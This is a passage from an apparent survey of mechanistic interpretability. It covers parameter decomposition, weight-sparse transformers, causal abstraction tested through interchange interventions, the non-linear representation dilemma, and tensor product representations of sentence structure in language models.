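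The decomposition also suggests that attention heads are not always the right units. One head in that layer attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a "previous token head". But other heads partly share this role. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the contribution of a single pair of query and key pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. A description of a single head would therefore miss part of the role.

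The roles add up less well than this example might suggest. The original model's loss was 2.71. Scaling each piece by its estimated importance raised the loss to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would harm the predictions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some pieces that seemed unimportant matter a great deal in combination. The researchers do not want perfect robustness, because an adversarial search can exploit random noise in circuits that are otherwise inactive, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

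### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested parameter decomposition on larger models. Their own method ties each piece of the weights to a feature of the activations and switches the piece on exactly when that feature is active. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of the original weight matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues rely partly on the model's final output.

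To compare the methods, they decomposed one matrix from each of three models. A judge model saw four examples that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
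| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The transcoder belongs in this comparison because Cao and colleagues show that it is a special case of parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues' method had found interpretable pieces in a small model, but it scored close to chance on the two larger models.

Cao and colleagues also removed pieces from the weights to change a chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, their edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as edits to random pieces, while edits using Bushnaq and colleagues' method were 0.9 times as well targeted. But Cao and colleagues' edits changed the chosen feature only 5.3% as much as the other features.

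Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But that requirement also discourages splitting, so without it their pieces may depend on dictionary size, as transcoder features do.

### Training with few connections

Researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that was unnecessary for a given task and examined what was left.

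One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the discovered circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Each part has a short description, and together the descriptions explain the model's answer.

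A model with sparse weights predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same size. Larger sparse models narrowed this gap, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit in a sparse model also does not show how an ordinary model performs the same task.

### What each choice leaves unexplained

Descriptions of neurons cover only the MLPs, so they do not explain how attention heads select tokens. They also give little information about the neurons' weak activations. Storing a fact can also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although most of these neurons stood for related concepts. A list of these concepts does not explain how their contributions combine to give the right answer.

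Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave a remainder, and the connections between their features can also mislead. In the example with two neurons, reading A when only B is present gives a total of −0.5, even though A and B are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They would occur even with a perfect set of features, because the features still have to share the residual stream. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A reader who treated every connection as a step in a program would therefore infer steps that never happen.

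Parameter decomposition accounts for all the weights, since the pieces and Δ add up to the original matrices. But the effect of one piece on the computation depends on the others, because the outputs of several pieces can meet at one neuron, which applies a fixed nonlinear function to their total. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly the pieces influence each other, but these graphs do not specify the functions that connect the pieces, so they are not enough to compute the model's output. Early results suggest that the interactions at neurons are simpler than they could have been.

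## How can a proposed meaning be tested by intervention?

A label for a component, such as "holds the sum of the first two numbers", is only a hypothesis. Researchers can check it by training a probe, a small extra model that predicts the quantity from the component's activations. But a probe can succeed by using information that the network never uses, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which this happens. The paper proposes changing the component's state instead, to see whether the output changes as it should if the label is correct.

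### Swapping one state

Their main example is a network that receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. One algorithm for this task has a single intermediate variable, S:

S = x + y
output = S + z

The hypothesis is that a particular component holds S. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

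To do the same in the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the component's state. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the component's state with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue. If the component holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network must output 12. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Here (1, 2, 3), the input of the altered run, is the base, and (4, 5, 6), which supplies the new state, is the source.

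One swap is weak evidence. The network would also output 12 if the component held x + z or y + z, but a better choice of source separates all the candidates:

| What the component holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 10 |
| y | 9 | 5 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 11 |
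| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, that is a million pairs. If a swap never makes the answer depend on the source's z, then z is not part of what the component contributes, even if its activations are correlated with z and a probe can decode z from them.

These swaps put the component in new contexts. The inserted state always comes from a real input, so the test uses only activations that the component can produce. The combination of that state with the rest of the network may still never occur in an ordinary run.

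### Intervening and translating

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) gives the general theory. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. Each model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces some of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable at 9.

To compare the models, we need a map τ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. In the basic version, τ assigns each variable its own group of neurons and a function that turns their activations into a value. Groups cannot overlap, and τ may ignore some neurons altogether. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

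τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

As in the homomorphism equation, two procedures must give the same result. One is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state. The other is to translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. In the adding example, both should give S = 9 and an output of 12.

Researchers know how to translate the inputs but not the intermediate states, so Geiger and colleagues derive the translations of these states from ordinary runs. If the input (4, 5, 6) puts the component in a certain state, that state means 9, because S is 9 on that input. The hypothesis fails at once if two inputs put the component in the same state but give S different values. States that no input produces have no translation.

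A second task in the paper takes four shapes as input, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The algorithm computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. On (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is false. If the state for the first pair is replaced with the one from (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), both pairs count as unequal, and the answer should become true. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm and checked it on every swap, including all 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources.

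Trained networks rarely agree perfectly with the algorithm, so researchers use a score called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score depends on which swaps the researchers sample, and it can be high even if the algorithm always fails to predict the network's output for a small group of inputs.

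### A variable spread across neurons

A network need not give S its own neurons. Suppose two neurons together hold S and z, with S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to it. For (1, 2, 3), both S and z are 3, so the activations are

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 4.2)

For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and z is 6, which gives (0.6, 10.8). If later layers recover S and z and add them, swapping only the first neuron's activation leads to an output of 5.76, and swapping only the second leads to 15.24. Neither neuron holds S. We have to change the activations along the direction of S and leave the rest alone:

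h′ = h + (r·s − r·h)r

Here h is the base state, s is the source state, and r is the direction, a unit vector. Since r·s = 9 and r·h = 3, h′ = (−0.6, 4.2) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 9). The later layers recover S = 9 and z = 3 from this state and output 12.

In practice nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds it by training. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations, performs swaps along the rotated axes, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the accuracy on held-out swaps. A variable may occupy several directions, as long as they are at right angles to each other and to those of the other variables.

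That last condition conflicts with superposition. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, so no rotation can give each of three overlapping features its own variable. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) discuss three concepts in a plane, which cannot all be set independently, and relax their definition of a causal model to accommodate this.

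### Two trained models

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small on the adding task until it could sum three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then searched each of its 12 layers for 256 directions that held a given quantity.

Pîslar and colleagues could find x, y and z separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted all the swaps. The best was x + y, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to z at y. The researchers infer that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combined algorithms that take different steps depending on the input. Combined algorithms that explain more of the inputs are less accurate.

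The hypothesis that the directions hold the total had perfect accuracy in every layer, even the first, where the network had not yet added anything. If a swap transfers everything about the source that affects the answer, the network gives the source's answer, whether or not it has added the numbers yet. The perfect score therefore shows only that 256 directions are enough to carry the relevant information.

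Geiger, Lu and colleagues had earlier studied a harder task, classifying the logical relation between two sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm solves it by comparing matching words, then the phrases that contain them, then the whole sentences. A model based on BERT, a transformer from 2018, classified 88% of the test examples correctly, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree. An older type of network classified 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

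### Agreement for the whole and for each component

Swaps compare complete runs, in which many components act together, so the outputs can match even if some rules of the algorithm have no counterpart of their own in the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) makes the difference between matching outputs and matching individual rules precise, using string diagrams to describe both the algorithm and the network.

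They call anything one can ask of a model a query, such as its output for a given input, or its output once someone has fixed S. Existing definitions of causal abstraction require the two models to agree on queries. Lorenz and Tull's stronger notion, component-level abstraction, also requires each component c of the algorithm to correspond to some piece p of the network, with

c(τ(v)) = τ(p(v))

for every input v that p can receive. One can translate the inputs and apply the algorithm's rule, or apply the piece of the network and translate the result. This gives each rule a meaning in the network that does not depend on testing the whole, and the meanings then combine as the wiring requires.

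The difference matters when components share parts. An unlabelled neuron might feed both the component for S and the component for z. Every swap may then give the right output even though the computations of S and z share that neuron. Englberger and Dhami check their condition one rule at a time, and they let researchers leave a variable out of the simplified graph only if it does not feed two different variables. In ordinary networks, many neurons do feed several others, because each layer feeds many neurons in the next. According to Lorenz and Tull, Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction, after which it is a special case of component-level abstraction. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples satisfy the stronger condition.

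In the strict version of component-level abstraction, τ changes nothing, so each rule must equal its piece of the network exactly. This rules out a match between the two programs that turn n into 2(n+1). Starting from 3, the one that adds first holds 4 halfway through, and the one that doubles first holds 6. If τ may halve the second program's halfway value and add 1, then 6 translates to 4, and the programs match step by step for every n.

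### Any algorithm for any network

If τ can make different arithmetic look the same, a sufficiently powerful map might make anything look like anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is nearly true. They replace the rotation in distributed alignment with any invertible map of a layer's activations, however complicated, and make five assumptions:

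- One could list all the possible inputs, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. They show that this almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it. This can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.
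- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, for all swaps that take their values from real inputs.

The adding task shows how such a match can arise. A network might add y and z first and never compute x + y. If its activations differ for every input, a map can rewrite them as a pair containing the value of x + y and a tag that identifies the input. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, "1-2-3"), and (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, "4-5-6"). Replacing the first entry of the first pair with that of the second gives (9, "1-2-3"). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map's designer is free to turn it back into activations that make the later layers output 12, the sum of 9 and 3. If the designer does the same for every other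 combination, the network passes all the tests. The map, rather than the network, has computed x + y, just as lookup tables supplied the meanings in the triviality proofs for languages.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps in practice. One experiment used the equality task with lists of numbers in place of shapes, and a small network that solved it almost perfectly. With rotations, the accuracy of the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work, which could suggest that only the first two layers represent the two comparisons. With flexible non-linear maps, the accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, and it was over 80% even for an untrained network with random weights. The accuracy of an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed near 50% with every type of map, which the researchers attribute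 to the maps still not being powerful enough.

For language models, the researchers chose a task with two names. In "Ana and Tom found a book. Tom gave it to", the next word should be "Ana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and they also fitted the two small trained models, though less well. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has learned nothing about who gives what to whom, so that knowledge must have come from training the map.

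Maxime Méloux and others found in a 2025 paper, cited by Sutter and colleagues, that many algorithms can be matched to the same network even without such extreme maps. Some of these explanations are compatible because one only adds detail to another, but others conflict. For example, the same component may hold x + y under one explanation and y + z under another. Unlike Fregean values, causal abstraction depends on a choice of map, and that choice can determine which of the conflicting explanations passes the test.

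### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not then apply. In their experiments with the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests the linear maps were detecting something the model had learned, but the researchers say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

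The restriction is safe only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues do not want to build that assumption into the theory, because it might hide real structure, and would rather treat each proposed division into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports clearly non-linear "onion" representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but identifies no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence in the literature that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Experiments with linear maps alone cannot settle this disagreement, because they would miss a non-linear variable.

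### Testing on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or that it would then work on new ones. In the adding task, the map has to assign activations to each combination of an input and a value of x + y. There are 1,000 inputs and 19 possible values, so a full table has 19,000 entries, and a table built from half of those entries contains no information about the other half.

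Sutter and colleagues found this weakness in the task with two names, where the map had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. They conclude that generalisation should be central to these tests. However, their other maps did work on unseen test examples, including for untrained networks. Those examples resembled the training data more closely, so anyone who requires generalisation must specify how different the new inputs should be.

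The test also has to cover the inputs about which people want to draw conclusions. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. A simplified model agrees with the original in both cases and counts as an abstraction under existing definitions, but it makes a wrong prediction when the inputs are 1 and 0. The post rejects the defence that the simplified model is valid for the original range of inputs, because people look for a network's algorithm partly to predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried.

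### Counting the complexity of the map

A third reply is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. A direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token takes 768 numbers to write down, whereas the table for the adding task would need a whole set of activations for each of its 19,000 entries. The Pythia results suggest that the complexity a map needs is informative about the network. Early in training, only the more complex maps matched the algorithm well, but by the end, maps with one or two layers were enough.

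It is hard to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can also learn a task by itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it, but none of these methods settled the argument.

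Causal abstraction can test an algorithm only after someone has thought of it. Gauderis and colleagues (2026) would start from the network instead, first searching for a short, faithful decomposition of it, then using that to suggest algorithms for distributed alignment search to test. They relate their refinements to strict component-level abstraction, which leaves no separate map between the two models' states in which a lookup table could be hidden. A table among the new components would raise the representation cost, and one in the labels would raise the interpretation cost, which is much harder to measure.

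## Are representations of complex inputs built from their parts?

A network that processes a sentence has to store several words at once and how they are arranged, whereas the adding network only had to store a number such as S. If the sentence network's internal states are compositional, the vector for "cats chase dogs" depends only on what the network stores for the three words and on their arrangement. Researchers then have to find the operation on vectors that corresponds to G in the homomorphism equation.

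### Adding up the words

The simplest proposal is that the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, where "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Much interpretability research, including work on sparse autoencoders, assumes something similar.

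This encoding satisfies the homomorphism equation, but it makes too many sentences synonymous. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Buridan's sum of terms had the same problem. A network that stored only such sums could not answer questions about who chased whom.

The binding problem, as cognitive scientists call it, is how to represent which features belong together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a network with one pattern of activity for each colour and one for each shape. A red apple and a green pear activate the same four patterns as a green apple and a red pear. Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks generalised less well than people mainly because the networks could not bind information flexibly. They did not expect ordinary training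 to fix this, and proposed building suitable mechanisms into the networks.

Another option is to keep addition but give every combination its own vector, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Zhang and McCoy (2026) object in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that natural language would need impractically many of these vectors. Ten thousand words and fifty roles would require 500,000, compared with 10,050 if each word and each role had its own vector. The larger set would be another lookup table, with nothing connecting the two vectors for "cats".

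### Binding words to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical scheme, the tensor product representation, in the late 1980s. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a matrix that contains each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

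T = f(1) ⊗ r(1) + f(2) ⊗ r(2) + ...

For example, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). We can leave out the verb, which contributes the same amount to both sentences. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subject, bound to its role | [1 0 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 1 0] |
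| Object, bound to its role | [0 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 0 0] |
| Sum of the matrices | [1 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The word vectors have the same sum in both sentences, but the matrices differ. A later part of the network can also recover the filler of a role, an operation called unbinding. To find the subject, it multiplies the matrix by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here u is (1, 0), which picks out the first column of the matrix. That column is (1, 0), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", for the second.

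The roles do not have to be at right angles. If the object role were (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would be [1 0 / 1 1], and multiplying it by u = (1, −1) would still give (1, 0). Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The parts can then be recovered from the whole, unlike the 4 and the 5 in 26, so these representations come close to satisfying the building principle.

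Networks store vectors, not matrices, and nothing makes them keep subjects in one tidy column. McCoy and colleagues therefore look for tensor products that have gone through a fixed linear transformation:

E = W(f(1) ⊗ r(1) + f(2) ⊗ r(2) + ...) + b

W turns the matrix into a vector of the right size and may stretch and rotate it, while b is a constant vector. The numbers in E may look meaningless, but the relations between different structures remain.

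Zhang and McCoy show that this equation would explain some familiar findings about networks. One is that vectors often support analogies. If ⟨2 1 7⟩ is the vector for the list 2, 1, 7, the equation implies

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. In small networks that copied or reversed lists, the vector closest to the calculated one was the right one 99.2% of the time. The equation also explains why simple linear probes can read out a word or digit, since unbinding is itself a linear operation.

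### Early measures of fit

Before anyone tested this equation on large models, *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a general measure called tree reconstruction error. The researcher must already know how each input divides into parts, and must choose a rule for combining vectors and a measure of distance. The method then searches for the part vectors that, when combined by the rule, come closest to the network's own vectors. The error is the average remaining distance.

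Suppose a network represents each of four objects by a single number, and the chosen rule is addition:

| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 | 7 |
| Green | 8 | 10 |

The error is zero, because blue = 0, green = 3, square = 5 and triangle = 7 reproduce every entry. If the green triangle's entry were 12, no choice of values would fit all four objects. The best choices would leave a total discrepancy of 2, or an average of 0.5 per object.

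Andreas proves that the error is zero for every input exactly when the homomorphism equation holds for the chosen rule. But if each input has a different division into parts and the rule can be any function, some rule always gives zero error, because it can list the right answer for each input. Zadrozny's tables worked the same way. Researchers therefore have to restrict the rule in advance.

A low error can also mean that the network represents very little. Andreas trained networks to recognise visual concepts, such as an 8 on a black background, from two example pictures. The error started low because the vectors hardly distinguished the inputs. It then rose as the vectors carried more information, and later fell as they carried less. Over ten training runs, the error and the amount of information had a correlation of 0.70. Andreas takes this as consistent with the idea that networks find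 compositional representations when they discard irrelevant detail.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the measure to language. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English sentences and tried to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two immediate parts, which makes this a test of local compositionality. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. In most cases a weighted sum plus a constant predicted best, even compared with a small neural network. For one kind of BERT vector, the rule was

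r("green eggs and ham") = 12 r("green eggs") + 20 r("and ham") + β

Even under this rule, swapping the two parts would change the prediction, because their weights differ. The predictions looked very accurate, but these models' vectors all point in similar directions, so a prediction can resemble the vector of an unrelated phrase. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by also comparing each prediction with the vector of a random phrase.

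Liu and Neubig then collected human ratings for 1,001 phrases, including idioms such as "sail under false colors" and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical pattern, such as "distribute among poor parishioners". If the vectors followed meaning, the idioms should have fitted the rule less well, but how well a phrase fitted mostly did not match people's judgements. Liu and Neubig conclude that the models may not distinguish compositional phrases from non-compositional ones. The vectors may instead mainly record which words are present, and the words of an idiom combine like any others.

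### Replacing a network's vectors

A predicted vector can be close to the real one and still lack something that later layers use. McCoy and colleagues address this with a method called DISCOVER. They record the vectors that a target network produces and fit the tensor product equation to them by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. They then feed the calculated vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own. The approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network still gives exactly the right output.

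Their first target was a small recurrent network, which reads a list of letters one at a time and compresses it into 64 numbers. A second part of the network then writes the list in reverse from those numbers alone. The fillers are the letters, but the roles could be many things, so the researchers tried five schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
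| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | 1 |

Bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of at least 99.98% on each of ten trained copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start from the end. The bag-of-words scheme, which is the additive encoding, also failed.

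McCoy and colleagues extended the test to four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. One kind was a standard transformer, which can keep each letter in a separate vector and so has little need to combine them. The researchers therefore also built a version whose output stage received only one vector. Bidirectional roles had an average accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 settings, and 0.973 when the one-vector transformer reversed lists.

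Having many adjustable numbers does not fully explain these results. The wickelrole scheme has far more roles than the bidirectional scheme but did worse in every setting. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles but often gave very different results. The best scheme also depended on the task. The bag-of-words scheme worked reasonably well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order does not matter.

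An experiment with an artificial language gives separate evidence that a network can learn about arrangement through training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, trained a small transformer on strings containing the pattern BAA or ABA. Tokens of type M accompanied BAA and tokens of type N accompanied ABA, so M and N could not be distinguished by counting A's and B's. The network separated A from B after 4,000 training steps and M from N after 39,200. A control network, trained on strings in which both types accompanied ABA, did not separate M from N in 1,500,000 steps.

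In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the experimenter chooses the roles, and a scheme that fits may contain more information than the network uses. For example, bidirectional roles include an item's distance from both the start and the end of a sequence, so they can fit a network that records only the distance from the start. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know whether some tensor product fits, not exactly which one.

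### Sentences in seven language models

A language model keeps a vector for every token in every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the full stop, the first token that can carry information about the whole sentence. They studied seven open models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector. The decoders perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced over 85% of word lists and over 50% of more complex sentences word for word.

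The researchers then gave the decoders vectors calculated from the equation. With roles for subject, verb and object, accuracy on the simple sentences was again perfect. On lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. They also worked well on the complex sentences, much better than roles based on grammar. This remained true when the decoders had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The representation of the full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

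On complex sentences, the decoders were more accurate with the calculated vectors than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has an imperfect tensor product structure, which the decoder learns to read and the equation reproduces without noise. But the comparison favours the equation because it is given the correct words and positions, so its vectors can include details that are unclear in the model's own.

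Zhang and McCoy measured the fit directly on another set of simple sentences. The equation explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models designed to represent whole texts, but for three ordinary language models the reported lower bound was 60%. The unexplained variation may be noise, or information unrelated to the subject, verb and object.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

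The decoders were new networks, so their success does not show that a language model itself uses the structure. To test whether one does, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS while it worked on six tasks in four domains. It had to calculate expressions such as "7 + −6 * 3", draw conclusions from two premises, predict the output of short Python programs, and change sentences into the passive, into the present tense or into questions. They replaced the vectors in every layer for all the tokens that could differ between problems, then let the model write its answer.

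In the best equation, each token's vector records that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped". The roles depend on the task and combine two positions, so "spy" has the role of a subject noun as seen from the verb. With vectors built this way, GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate on all six tasks as with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

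The score measures whether answers are correct, not whether they match the model's usual answers. Two versions of a model can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, which matters most for the logic task, where GPT-OSS was right only 76% of the time. The advantage of task-specific roles is also less clear for the language tasks, where roles based only on word order did almost as well and the task-specific scheme had more roles.

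The equation describes finished vectors, but McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model computes tensor products. They compare their work to a biologist describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. Whether a network also works out intermediate results step by step is a separate question.

### Moving a word to another role

If a vector really is a sum of bound pairs, one should be able to take out a single pair and put in another. For a list with left-to-right roles, the edit is

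E(Q, M, Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

and the network should then behave as if the list were Q, M, U. Activation patching copies a state from another run, but here the equation supplies the change. In the letter networks, such edits almost always worked.

Edits to GPT-OSS take more work because each word affects the vectors of all later tokens. Turning "spy" into "astronaut" requires editing the vector for "spy" and every vector after it. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average accuracy was 90.3%. In one arithmetic example, changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

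Other edits keep the words but change their roles. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtract "polite" as an adjective of the object and add it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

| What moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An adjective, from object to subject | 0.980 |
| A relative clause, from object to subject | 0.958 |
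| A prepositional phrase, from object to subject | 0.892 |
| A letter, from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Two numbers in a calculation, which swap places | 0.978 |

If a relative clause moves from a singular noun to a plural one, the model also has to change the verb inside the clause.

When the researchers edited only the word's own vector, changing the filler still worked almost as well, but changing the role worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity therefore seems to be fairly local to its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over many tokens. An interpreter who examined one token at a time would miss much of that structure.

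McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits only change a word's place in the order. They used pairs of edits that move an adjective from fifth to eighth place but differ in grammar. One edit moves "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian". The other makes the same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", where "librarian" is part of the phrase that describes the object. If only word order mattered, each edit should work on the other sentence. With prepositional phrases, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong edit at most 7%. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, so in those sentences the edits seem to depend partly on word order.

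These edits are stronger evidence than a map trained to pass an intervention test, as in Sutter and colleagues' work. McCoy and colleagues train the equation only to match the network's vectors, so the edits test it on something it was not trained to do.

### Pairs that the equation has not seen

The equation can succeed without any real binding. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can store a separate vector for every pair, which recreates the table of 500,000 entries. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial network that assigned an unrelated random vector to each pair of letter and position. DISCOVER approximated this network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones. On a network built from true tensor products, it handled new pairs too.

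They therefore fitted the equation again with some pairs left out. For instance, the data might not include C in third place, but would include C in other places and other letters in third place. They also added a penalty that discourages using more dimensions than necessary. In trials on three language models with five pairs left out at once, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it.

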